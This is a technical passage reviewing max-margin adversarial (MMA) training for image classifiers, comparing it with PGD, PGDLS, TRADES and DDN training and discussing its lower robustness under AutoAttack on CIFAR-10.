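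The propositions also assume that the search has found the exact boundary point, which no practical search can guarantee. The formula of Xu and colleagues also holds at a locally nearest boundary point, one closer to the image than any other boundary point around it, but it then describes only the distance to that part of the boundary. Mądry and colleagues argue similarly that in standard training, a step computed at a local maximum of the loss still helps against an attacker confined to the area around that maximum. A point that is not even locally optimal may be useless. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example from standard training in which a suboptimal perturbation produces a gradient of zero, so the weights don't change.

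### Conflicts between examples

The propositions concern one example at a time, but all examples share the same weights. In the linear example, a second input of the same class at (−1, 2) has a score of 5, a margin of 1 and a boundary point at (−1.6, 1.2). The gradient of its margin in w is (−0.32, 0.24), which points directly opposite to the first input's gradient. If b stays fixed, the boundary remains a line through the origin, and turning it away from one input turns it towards the other.

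| Change to w | Margin of (2, 1) | Margin of (−1, 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Add the first input's gradient, (0.16, −0.12) | 2.04 | 0.92 | 2.96 |
| Add the sum of both gradients, (−0.16, 0.12) | 1.96 | 1.08 | 3.04 |

Maximising the average margin therefore allows individual margins to shrink. In this example, the input with the smaller margin gains only because its gradient is larger.

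MMA doesn't follow the gradient of the average margin exactly either, because it treats the scalar in Proposition 2.1 as a constant, as Xu and colleagues point out. This changes only the length of the step for a single image, but it also changes the direction for a batch. If the logit margin has a slope of 5 at one image's boundary point and 50 at another's, the true gradient weights the first image's loss gradient ten times as heavily as the second's, while MMA weights them equally.

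Xu and colleagues measured how often margins shrink during standard adversarial training. They started from two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training and no robustness and one that already withstood PGD on 42% of images. For each network, they took one training step at radius 8/255 on a batch of images and used their formula to calculate whether each image's margin was growing or shrinking at that moment. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% had shrinking margins in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step was computed on these same images. In response, they developed DyART, which prioritizes the smallest margins.

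These losses could also occur without conflicts between images. Standard training computes its gradients at the worst perturbation within 8/255, which for these images lies beyond the boundary, so even a step on a single image can reduce that image's margin.

### Training with a fixed radius

Theorem 3.1 of Ding and colleagues describes how a step of standard adversarial training affects the margin of one image. It assumes that the step lowers the worst-case value of the loss L within the radius ε.

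Let ρ be the highest loss within ε before the step. After the step, every perturbation within ε has a loss below ρ, so the shortest perturbation with loss ρ is now longer than ε. The step has therefore moved the contour L = ρ away from the image. The effect on the margin depends on where this contour lies relative to the boundary, L = 0.

- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and the contour is the boundary itself, so the margin grows.
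- If ε is smaller than the margin, the contour lies between the image and the boundary. The distance to it is a lower bound on the margin, and the step raises this lower bound.
- If ε is larger than the margin, the contour lies beyond the boundary. The step raises only an upper bound on the margin, and the boundary itself may move closer.

Suppose the logit margin at distance t from an image is 10 − t, with distances in units of 1/255. It reaches zero at t = 10, so the margin is 10. Within a training radius of 15, the lowest logit margin is −5. A step that changes the logit margin to 4 − 8t/15 raises the lowest value to −4 but reduces the margin from 10 to 7.5.

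For example, the lowest logit margin within a training radius ε of 6 might be 4. If a step raises it to 5, the margin must still be greater than 6, but the margin could fall from 10 to 8 if the logit margin drops steeply beyond the radius. A higher lower bound therefore prevents the margin from falling below ε but doesn't guarantee a larger margin.

The theorem shows only that the margin may shrink along the way when the radius is larger than the margin, and training can still succeed. Most margins are close to zero at the start of training, so any useful radius is larger than they are, yet standard adversarial training works at a radius of 8/255. If repeated steps bring the worst-case loss within radius ε below zero, the margin is by definition larger than ε.

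### Margins under PGD and MMA training

Ding and colleagues looked for this effect by tracking the l2 margins of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. After each pass through the data, they estimated these margins with 1,000 steps of the DDN attack. They compared a network trained with a fixed radius of 2.5 (PGD-2.5) to an MMA network with a hinge threshold of 3.0 (MMA-3.0).

In both networks, most margins started near zero and the average grew. By the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 in PGD-2.5, compared with 20.4% in MMA-3.0. PGD training had also pushed some margins above its radius of 2.5. Ding and colleagues concluded that PGD training enlarges the margins of easy images but does little to enlarge those of hard ones.

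Much of the difference may come from clean accuracy. Misclassified images have a margin of zero, so all of them fall below 0.05. PGD-2.5 misclassified 34.83% of the test images and MMA-3.0 misclassified 17.89%. If the error rates on the sampled training images were similar to these test error rates, misclassified images would account for nearly all the margins below 0.05 in both networks.

The histograms show that PGD-2.5 left more images with almost no margin, but they don't show that the upper-bound effect was the cause. A large radius is known to lower clean accuracy, and the comparison did not include a network trained with a smaller one. Most margins in PGD-2.5 also moved away from zero, even though they had started below the training radius. PGD-2.5 had the larger mean l2 margin of the two networks, so the result is about how the margins were distributed rather than their average size.

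### Raising the radius gradually

In the other test, which used the l-infinity norm, standard adversarial training collapsed at a fixed radius of 24/255 but worked when Ding and colleagues raised the radius gradually from zero. They call this method PGD with linear scaling (PGDLS). They use Theorem 3.1 to explain the difference, arguing that a small radius is less likely to exceed the margins early on, so training raises lower bounds on the margins instead of upper bounds.

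The success of PGDLS is only weak evidence for this explanation. PGDLS uses the same schedule for every image, and its final radius was larger than most of the margins. The network misclassified more than three quarters of the test images under attacks of size 16/255, yet training at 24/255 did not collapse again. Standard training at a fixed radius of 20/255 did not collapse either, although margins are just as small at the start.

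Liu and colleagues explain such failures without referring to margins. They proved that for a linear classifier and a large enough radius, setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss, so the classifier gives the same output for every image. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but these usually start with weights near zero. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a larger radius led to smaller gradients, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values. In small ReLU networks, a whole layer can also start to output zero for every training image, which blocks the gradients to earlier layers and leaves the network with a constant output.

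In experiments, raising the radius gradually helped even where a fixed radius worked. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, it increased the robust accuracy of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, from 42.74% to 44.31% against a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, it made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Raising the learning rate gradually did not have this benefit.

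An experiment by Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, comes closer to separating the two explanations. They also found that training directly at large radii failed. They then took CIFAR-10 networks already trained at 8/255 and trained them for five more passes through the data, switching straight to a larger radius. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 200 steps of PGD, with a standard network trained at 8/255 for comparison.

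| Training radius | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

After training at 8/255, only 18% of images withstand attacks of size 16/255, so most margins were smaller than 16/255 when training switched to that radius. Training still raised robust accuracy at 16/255 to 32%. Switching to 32/255 was much less successful, with a clean accuracy of 33%, although that is still better than guessing.

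Shaeiri and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shape of the loss. They measured the adversarial loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. When the initial weights were random, the loss was roughly convex for small radii but not for large ones, and a non-convex loss makes it harder for gradient descent to reach good weights. When the initial weights had already been trained at a smaller radius, the loss was close to convex for large radii too.

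Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not help. Such a network classifies well but has very small margins, so some initial robustness seems necessary. Margins could still matter if training fails only when the radius is many times larger than the margin, but Theorem 3.1 distinguishes only between radii above and below the margin.

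## Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training and its reported results

MMA searches for each image's boundary point and lowers the loss there, which, by the result in the previous section, moves the boundary away from the image. Ding and colleagues started from an objective that directly rewards larger margins, then replaced the parts that made training unstable.

### The objective and its hinge

Let S⁺ be the training images that the classifier currently gets right and S⁻ the ones it gets wrong. The MMA objective is

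minimise over θ: Σ over S⁺ of max{0, d_max − d(x, y)} + β · Σ over S⁻ of J(x, y)

Here d is the margin, J is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy, and β sets the balance between the two sums. Each correctly classified image contributes the amount by which its margin falls short of the hinge threshold d_max. Suppose d_max is 12 and three such images have margins of 2, 6 and 15, all in units of 1/255. They contribute 10, 6 and 0. One more unit of margin on either of the first two images lowers the objective by 1, while more margin on the third does not change it.

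Misclassified images need a separate term because their margin is zero. For most of them, it stays at zero after a small change in the weights, so it provides no gradient for training. The classification loss first moves these images to the correct side of the boundary. The older loss of Elsayed and colleagues has the same hinge but, as Brooks and colleagues describe it, gives misclassified images a negative margin. Their penalty therefore exceeds the threshold, and one formula covers both correctly classified and misclassified images.

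### The soft logit margin loss

The derivation in the previous section used minus the logit margin as the loss:

LM(x, y) = max over j ≠ y of f_j(x) − f_y(x)

Ding and colleagues found its gradients unstable in practice. The maximum picks out a single rival class, and where two rivals tie, a tiny change in the image switches the gradient from one rival's score to the other's. The loss also ignores the scores of all the remaining classes. They therefore replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation, which gives the soft logit margin (SLM) loss:

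SLM(x, y) = log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(f_j(x)) − f_y(x)

With K classes, the sum has K − 1 terms. It is at least as large as its largest term and at most K − 1 times as large. Taking logarithms gives

SLM − log(K − 1) ≤ LM ≤ SLM

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, log(K − 1) is about 2.2. The two losses are nearly equal when one incorrect class scores far above the other incorrect ones, and they differ by about 2.2 when all nine incorrect classes have the same score. With only two classes, the losses are identical.

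SLM is never smaller than LM, so it reaches zero no later than LM on any path away from the image. The distance to the nearest point where SLM is zero is therefore a lower bound on the margin, and MMA enlarges this lower bound. AN-PGD searches for the boundary formed by these points, where the true class has a probability of exactly one half. Some correctly classified images already lie beyond this boundary. For example, if a cat picture gets a probability of 0.4 for cat and at most 0.1 for every other class, the prediction is right but the lower bound is zero.

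### Why cross-entropy can replace it

MMA uses the SLM loss to find the boundary point but trains with cross-entropy. Writing p for the probability of the true class,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(SLM)), so cross-entropy = −log p = log(1 + exp(SLM))

Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

∇_θ cross-entropy = (1 − p) · ∇_θ SLM

The two gradients always point in the same direction and differ only by the factor 1 − p. At an exact boundary point, p is one half for every image, so switching to cross-entropy has the same effect as halving the learning rate for the SLM loss.

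The factor matters only when the search misses the boundary. If it stops short, at a point where p is 0.9, cross-entropy scales the gradient by 0.1. If it overshoots to a point where p is 0.01, the scaling is 0.99. That overshoot gets almost twice the weight of a point exactly on the boundary, although it is less informative about where the boundary is. AN-PGD should rarely miss by much along its search direction. Ding and colleagues preferred cross-entropy because it let them use one loss for both boundary points and clean images, which they report stabilised training.

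### One training step

MMA stores a radius for every training image. All the radii start at a small minimum value, and each step then works as follows:

1. Classify a batch of images and split it into correct and wrong predictions.
2. For each correctly classified image, look up its stored radius.
3. Run AN-PGD from that radius to find a boundary point, and store the distance to this point as the new radius.
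4. If the distance is below d_max, put the boundary point into the training batch with the image's true label. If not, leave it out.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the boundary points and on the misclassified images, add the clean loss described below, and update the weights.

The update in step 5 is the same as in standard adversarial training, except that the perturbation length differs from image to image. Ding and colleagues describe this as choosing the "correct" ε for each data point.

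### The clean loss

Training on the margin loss alone produced the flat loss surfaces mentioned earlier. The margin loss acts at the boundary point, where the cross-entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, and it doesn't reward a low loss at the image. If the true class has a probability of 0.6 at the image, the loss rises only from 0.51 to 0.69 on the way to the boundary. If the probability is 0.95, the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69 over the same distance, which gives PGD a much steeper slope to follow.

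Ding and colleagues therefore added the ordinary loss on all clean images:

total loss = 1/3 × cross-entropy on all clean images + 2/3 × MMA loss

Each image ends up with one of three combinations of weights.

| Image | Weight on the clean image | Weight on the boundary point |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1 | None |
| Correct, distance below d_max | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct, distance above d_max | 1/3 | None |

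Including the clean loss lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness, although a large share of clean images in the loss might be expected to do the opposite. With a hinge threshold of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, the network trained without the clean loss had a clean accuracy of 86.11% and a robust accuracy of 46.31% at 8/255 and 15.98% at 16/255. With the clean loss, these were 84.36%, 47.18% and 18.91%. This fits the explanation that a steeper loss surface helps AN-PGD find perturbations worth training on. It also means that the clean loss is not why MMA networks have higher clean accuracy than networks trained at a large fixed radius.

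### The experiments

Ding and colleagues tested MMA on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with separate networks for the l-infinity and l2 norms. For MNIST they used LeNet5, a small convolutional network. For CIFAR-10 they used WideResNet-28-4, which has 28 layers and is four times as wide as the basic design. They trained each configuration twice with different random seeds.

The number in each model's name is its main setting. PGD-8 is standard adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, PGDLS-16 raises the radius gradually to 16/255, and MMA-32 has a hinge threshold of 32/255. The experimenters kept the checkpoint with the largest average margin from each training run. This criterion matches MMA's objective but is less natural for PGD-8, whose user presumably wants the checkpoint that does best at 8/255.

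The robustness test used the combination of PGD and transfer attacks described in the first section. For CIFAR-10 in the l-infinity norm, the attack radii were 4/255, 8/255 and so on up to 32/255.

The table shows results from the first run of each model. The last two columns are averages over the eight radii, with and without clean accuracy as a ninth value.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average with clean | Average without clean |
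|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 27.27% | 20.03% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 28.28% | 23.21% |
| PGDLS-16 | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 28.44% | 23.16% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 26.87% | 19.15% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 28.86% | 21.65% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 29.39% | 22.51% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 30.46% | 23.65% |

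MMA compares most favourably with PGD-8. MMA-32 has about the same clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 as PGD-8, but it withstands attacks of size 16/255 on 18.91% of the images, compared with 12.33% for PGD-8. The gap at 16/255 was similar in the second runs, which used a different seed (18.24% and 12.49%). MMA-32's slight lead at 8/255 disappeared in those runs, where it scored 45.95% and PGD-8 scored 46.09%.

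Ding and colleagues claimed that MMA's results depend less on its hyperparameter than PGD training's do on its own, that MMA does better on average over many radii, and that it removes the need to choose a radius. The table supports these claims to different degrees.

### Sensitivity to the hinge threshold

MMA is clearly less sensitive to d_max than standard adversarial training and PGDLS are to their training radii. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers MMA's clean accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and raises its robust accuracy at 8/255 by 3.8 points. Over a similar range, standard adversarial training collapses, and even PGDLS loses 27 points of clean accuracy as its final radius increases from 8/255 to 24/255.

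PGD-24 trains every image on perturbations of up to 24/255, including images whose margin is only 1/255. MMA-32 trains such an image on a perturbation of about 1/255, and d_max has no effect on it. d_max affects only images with margins above it, and at 32/255 there are few of those. Only 0.81% of the test images withstood attacks of size 32/255 on MMA-32, compared with 24.07% at 12/255 on MMA-12. Margins on the training images are probably larger, but a d_max of 32/255 can't be excluding many of them, and raising it further should change little. d_max is therefore easy to set, since any sufficiently large value will do.

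Setting the threshold too low reduces robustness. Against attacks of size 8/255, MMA-12 is 3 points less robust than PGD-8, even though its threshold is 1.5 times the attack size. PGD-8 trains hard images on perturbations of up to 8/255, whereas MMA-12 trains them on perturbations as small as their current margins.

### The average over radii

MMA-32 has a higher average than any single PGD or PGDLS network in the table, but only if the average includes clean accuracy. It leads PGDLS-16 by 0.95 points. Its 13.7-point lead in clean accuracy, one of the nine values averaged, adds 1.52 points to this difference, and its net deficit across the eight attacked radii subtracts 0.57. Without clean accuracy, PGD-16 and PGDLS-16 both have higher averages than MMA-32.

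Neither average is obviously the right one. Users care about clean accuracy, and a network that misclassifies almost a third of ordinary images is of limited use however well it resists attacks. But the average that includes clean accuracy doesn't measure robustness. It ranks MMA-32 above PGD-16, even though MMA-32 is not more robust over this range of radii.

The mean margin avoids this choice because it equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives mean margins, in units of 1/255, of about 8.1 for PGD-8, 8.8 for PGD-16 and PGDLS-16, 8.9 for MMA-32 and 9.3 for TRADES. All of these are probably too high, since stronger attacks would lower the curves. The estimates suggest that MMA, which is designed to enlarge the average margin, achieved about the same average as standard adversarial training with a well-chosen radius.

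The two models differ in how their margins are spread over the test images. PGD-16 misclassifies 31% of the images, which therefore have no margin, and has large margins on many of the others. MMA-32 misclassifies only 16% and has fewer images with margins above 12/255. The l2 histograms in the previous section show the same pattern.

Ding and colleagues also built an ensemble that takes a majority vote among several PGDLS networks, each trained up to a different radius. Its average accuracy, including clean accuracy, was 29.52%, slightly higher than MMA-32's, but its clean accuracy was 76.73%. It also needs several networks to classify each image, while MMA needs one.

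### Choosing a radius

MMA replaces the fixed training radius with a perturbation length for each image that changes during training. The user still has to choose d_max, but according to the results above, it can be a large number.

MMA-32 offers a reasonable compromise to someone who doesn't know how strong the attacks will be, without the need to train a series of networks at different radii. Someone who expects attacks of size 16/255 and cares little about clean accuracy would do better with PGD-16, which scores 22.73% against them. For attacks of size 8/255, MMA-32 has no reliable advantage over PGD-8. Training with an adaptive radius still involves a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The balance between them follows from the objective, which values a unit of margin equally on every image whose margin is below the threshold.

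### TRADES and the size of the networks

TRADES, which trains with a single fixed radius, has the highest average in the table by either definition of the average. It beats MMA-32 by 5.7 points at 8/255 and by half a point in clean accuracy. MMA-32 is ahead from 16/255 upwards, but by less than 2 points at any radius. These results don't show that adapting the radius to each image works better than a good method that uses one radius for all.

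However, the TRADES network in this comparison is almost certainly much larger than the MMA network. Its clean accuracy of 84.92% exactly matches that of the WideResNet-34-10 in the TRADES paper's main results. That network has 34 layers, a width factor of 10 and about 46 million weights, while the WideResNet-28-4 that Ding and colleagues trained has about 6 million weights.

It is hard to say how much of the lead comes from model size. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies the clean image correctly and its prediction does not change anywhere within the perturbation radius. They call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. Wider networks had higher clean accuracy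 but lower perturbation stability. With the same weight on the TRADES penalty, a width factor of 5 gave slightly higher robust accuracy than a width factor of 10. They conclude that wide networks need a larger penalty weight to benefit from their size, and that a weight tuned on a small network can reduce robustness when reused on a wide one.

Size also has different effects in different parts of a network. A WideResNet has three stages, whose widths can be set separately. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports experiments with standard adversarial training that reduced the width factor of one stage at a time below 10. Reducing it to 4 in either of the first two stages harmed robustness, but narrowing the last stage could improve it. The WideResNet-28-4 is narrow in all three stages, so these effects may partly cancel.

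For the same training time, adding depth can improve robustness more than adding width. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a network with 46 layers and a width factor of 15 was 0.96 points more robust than one with 28 layers and a width factor of 20, although both took about five hours to train. Clean accuracy rose consistently with network size.

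Judging by these studies, a smaller TRADES network would probably have lower clean accuracy than the one in the table. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 might fall too, but the width experiments of Wu and colleagues make it doubtful that size alone explains the 5.7-point difference. None of the studies trained TRADES on a WideResNet-28-4 or MMA on a WideResNet-34-10, either of which would have been a more direct test. The comparison with PGD-8, PGD-16 and PGDLS-16 does not have this problem, because those networks share MMA's architecture.

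### MNIST

On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the l-infinity attacks had radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average in this table includes clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean | 0.3 | 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-0.3 | 98.96% | 91.76% | 0.22% | 76.97% |
| PGD-0.4 | 96.64% | 86.49% | 77.47% | 89.37% |
| PGDLS-0.4 | 98.98% | 93.01% | 78.96% | 93.07% |
| MMA-0.45 | 98.95% | 92.59% | 85.24% | 94.13% |

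PGD-0.3 shows the danger of training at a fixed radius more clearly than any CIFAR-10 network. It correctly classifies nine in ten images under attacks of radius 0.3, the size it trained on, but almost none at 0.4. MMA-0.45's accuracy falls by only 7 percentage points between the same two radii. Training at a fixed radius of 0.4 fixes PGD-0.3's weakness but lowers accuracy on clean images and under attacks of radius 0.3.

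Much of this second problem seems to come from the difficulty of starting at a large radius, since PGDLS-0.4 matches MMA-0.45 in clean accuracy and is slightly more robust at 0.3. MMA's remaining advantage is a 6-point lead at 0.4. Its threshold of 0.45 is larger than that attack, whereas PGDLS-0.4 never trained on perturbations larger than 0.4. Robust and clean accuracy conflict less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so a method can enlarge nearly all the margins at once, which suits MMA best.

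For the l2 norm on MNIST, the differences were smaller. MMA with a threshold of 4 averaged about 62% accuracy over clean images and attacks of length 1 to 4, and the best fixed-radius PGD network averaged about 60%.

### The l2 norm on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 in the l2 norm, the attacks had lengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and the average again includes clean accuracy. The last row shows results for a network that Rony and colleagues trained with their DDN attack. Ding and colleagues ran this network through the same test.

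| Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1.0 | 83.25% | 66.69% | 46.08% | 11.92% | 39.70% |
| PGD-2.0 | 71.05% | 59.76% | 47.85% | 23.15% | 41.78% |
| MMA-1.0 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 37.75% | 4.74% | 35.55% |
| MMA-2.0 | 84.22% | 65.91% | 45.66% | 14.18% | 40.48% |
| MMA-3.0 | 82.11% | 64.22% | 46.41% | 17.85% | 41.59% |
| DDN training | 89.05% | 66.51% | 39.02% | 5.02% | 36.23% |

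Even with clean accuracy included, MMA does not have the best average here. PGD-2.0 is 0.2 points ahead of MMA-3.0, although its clean accuracy is 11 points lower. Compared with PGD-1.0, MMA-3.0 is about a point less accurate on clean data and 2.5 points less accurate at a radius of 0.5, but 6 points more accurate at a radius of 2.0. The claim about averages therefore holds less well in this norm than in the l-infinity norm.

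The threshold also had more influence. From MMA-1.0 to MMA-3.0, robust accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose by 8.7 points and clean accuracy fell by 5.9. Most of the change came between 1.0 and 2.0, as expected if d_max stops having an effect once it exceeds most margins.

### Training on DDN examples

Around the same time as MMA, Rony and colleagues also trained on perturbations close to the decision boundary. They ran 100 steps of the DDN attack on each training image and trained the network on the nearest adversarial example found. They also aimed to push the boundary away from the image, but they offered this as an intuition and noted that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of standard adversarial training. Ding and colleagues use their propositions to argue why such training should enlarge margins.

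DDN training and MMA differ most on images with large margins. DDN training sets a maximum perturbation length, which was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on MNIST. If the nearest adversarial example is further away than that, DDN training shortens the perturbation to the maximum and trains on the resulting point, which the network usually still classifies correctly. This is close to what standard adversarial training does for such an image. MMA omits the image's boundary point and uses only the clean loss.

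DDN training on CIFAR-10 began with 200 passes through the clean images and used adversarial examples only for the last 30 passes, while MMA trains on boundary points from the beginning. DDN also starts every search afresh instead of from a stored radius, which is one reason it needs more gradient steps than AN-PGD.

Rony and colleagues reported that their DDN-trained network had a robust accuracy of 67.6% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But the comparison favours DDN training, because Rony and colleagues trained their network on l2 perturbations, the same kind used in the test, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained theirs on l-infinity perturbations.

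The table above gives a fairer comparison. MMA-1.0 and the DDN network have the same limit of 1.0, and their results are within 1.3 points of each other at every radius shown. The DDN network is slightly ahead, but it is a WideResNet-28-10 with about six times as many weights. MMA-2.0 and MMA-3.0 are far more robust than either at radii of 1.0 and above. That advantage seems to come mainly from their larger thresholds, and the comparison included no DDN network with a larger maximum length.

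## MMA retested with stronger attacks

The robust accuracies in the previous section come from attacks that Ding and colleagues ran on their own networks. They are upper bounds, because a better attack may succeed where those failed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested 49 published networks, including three trained with MMA, using a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. All but one of the 49 were less robust than originally reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. MMA-32's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5.74 points lower than reported, which put it behind the standard adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

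### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, so its results don't depend on how well someone tunes it. Croce and Hein blame many overestimates of robustness on a badly chosen step size, an unsuitable loss or the use of only one kind of attack.

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the search. The step size starts at twice the radius. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, the search restarts from the best perturbation so far.

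The four attacks are:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do.
2. Targeted APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, in nine runs of 100 steps. Each run aims at a different wrong class.
3. Targeted FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class, again in nine runs of 100 steps.
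4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that help, with a limit of 5,000 queries to the network.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes, so nine runs cover every wrong class.

The DLR loss divides the logit margin by another gap between scores. If z_y is the score of the true class and z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are all the scores in descending order, then

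DLR = −(z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j) / (z₁ − z₃)

Suppose the true class scores 5 and the next two classes score 4 and 1. The DLR loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the loss, but it shrinks the factor 1 − p in the cross-entropy gradient from 0.28 to about 0.00005, ignoring the other classes. At larger scales, the computer rounds this gradient to zero, which is why PGD failed on the network with very large scores described earlier.

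The targeted version replaces the highest rival score with the score of the target class t, and adjusts the denominator:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This rule matters because the attacks fail on different images, and sometimes one fails completely. Croce and Hein tested a defence that makes the network's scores jump abruptly as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. Targeted APGD lowered it to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44% and the four attacks together to 18.50%.

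### Results for MMA-32 on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 for MMA-32 and for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The untargeted DLR and FAB attacks, which are not part of AutoAttack, used five random restarts.

| Attack | MMA-32 | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.36% | 87.14% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 50.12% | 44.75% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 50.26% | 46.03% |
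| APGD, targeted DLR | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.18% | 45.41% |
| FAB, targeted | 42.47% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 55.53% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% |
| Originally reported | 47.18% | 47.04% |

MMA-32 is 5.4 points more robust than the other network under APGD with cross-entropy, but 2.6 points less robust under AutoAttack. Targeted APGD accounts for nearly all of the change. The other three attacks broke only another 30 of the 10,000 test images (0.30%). The untargeted FAB result matches the originally reported 47.18% by coincidence.

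AutoAttack affected the two networks more unevenly than the last row suggests, because the original figures came from different attacks. In their own tests, Ding and colleagues measured 44.68% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, only 0.64 points above the AutoAttack result. For TRADES, they measured 52.92%, and AutoAttack gave 53.08% at a slightly smaller radius. Their attacks were therefore about as strong as AutoAttack on the Mądry and TRADES networks, but overestimated the robustness of MMA-32 by 5.74 points.

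As a result, TRADES's lead over MMA-32 grows from 5.7 to 11.6 points. Croce and Hein list the TRADES network as a WideResNet-34-10, so part of this lead may still come from the network's larger size.

### Why targeted attacks found more

Running untargeted attacks for longer would not have closed the gap. Croce and Hein attacked MMA-32 with six variants of PGD and with APGD, using three losses and five restarts of 100 steps each. All 21 combinations of attack and loss left its robust accuracy between 49% and 52%. The targeted DLR attack used more steps in total, 900 compared with 500 for the untargeted one. But giving APGD with cross-entropy five runs instead of one lowered robust accuracy only from 50.12% to 49.36%.

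What matters is the class that the attack moves towards. In the three-class example from the section on estimating distances, class A scores 3.5 at the image, class B 2.8 and class C 2.5. In the l2 norm, the boundary with C is 0.1 away and the boundary with B is 0.14 away. Suppose the attacker may use perturbations of length up to 0.12:

- An untargeted attack on the logit margin starts by moving towards B, the highest-scoring rival. It ends at (0.428, 0.404), where A scores 2.90 and B 2.80, so the attack fails.
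- An attack targeted at C ends at (0.572, 0.404), where C scores 3.53 and A 3.33, so it succeeds.

In this example, an untargeted attack could also succeed from a random starting point where C already scores above B. With thousands of pixels, random changes mostly cancel out, so they are less likely to change which rival scores highest. This would explain why restarts helped so little on MMA-32.

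Cross-entropy has a related problem. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + sum over j ≠ y of p_j ∇z_j

where p_j is the probability of class j. It combines a push that lowers the true class's score with pushes that raise each rival's score, weighted by that rival's probability. If raising different rivals requires changing the same pixels in opposite directions, these pushes partly cancel. The attack may then lower the true class's score without bringing any single rival close enough to overtake it.

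*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another way an untargeted attack can fail, even with only two classes. In its example, the input is a single number, currently 0, and the attacker may change it by up to 2 in either direction. Moving up lowers the true class's score, and moving down raises the rival's score. The first effect is stronger at the starting point, so the attack moves to +2, where the classifier is still right, although it would have succeeded at −2.

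To test for this in real networks, Ma and colleagues ran PGD on the two parts of the loss separately. On a standard adversarially trained network, raising only the highest wrong-class score was a weaker attack than using the whole loss, but on four other defended networks it was stronger. In those four, the part of the loss that lowers the true class's score had been pointing PGD in a worse direction.

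Imbalanced gradients may also contribute to the MMA result. Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted DLR attacks on 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Robust accuracy was a median of 2.75 points lower under the targeted attack than the untargeted one, but 8.52 points lower for MMA-32. Only three networks had larger drops, of about 12 points each, and all three used defences for which Ma and colleagues had found strongly imbalanced gradients. This evidence is indirect, since a large drop can have other causes. Ma and colleagues also identify label smoothing as a major cause of imbalance. Label smoothing replaces a training label of 100% for one class with a softer mixture. MMA doesn't use it, so any imbalance in MMA's gradients must have another cause.

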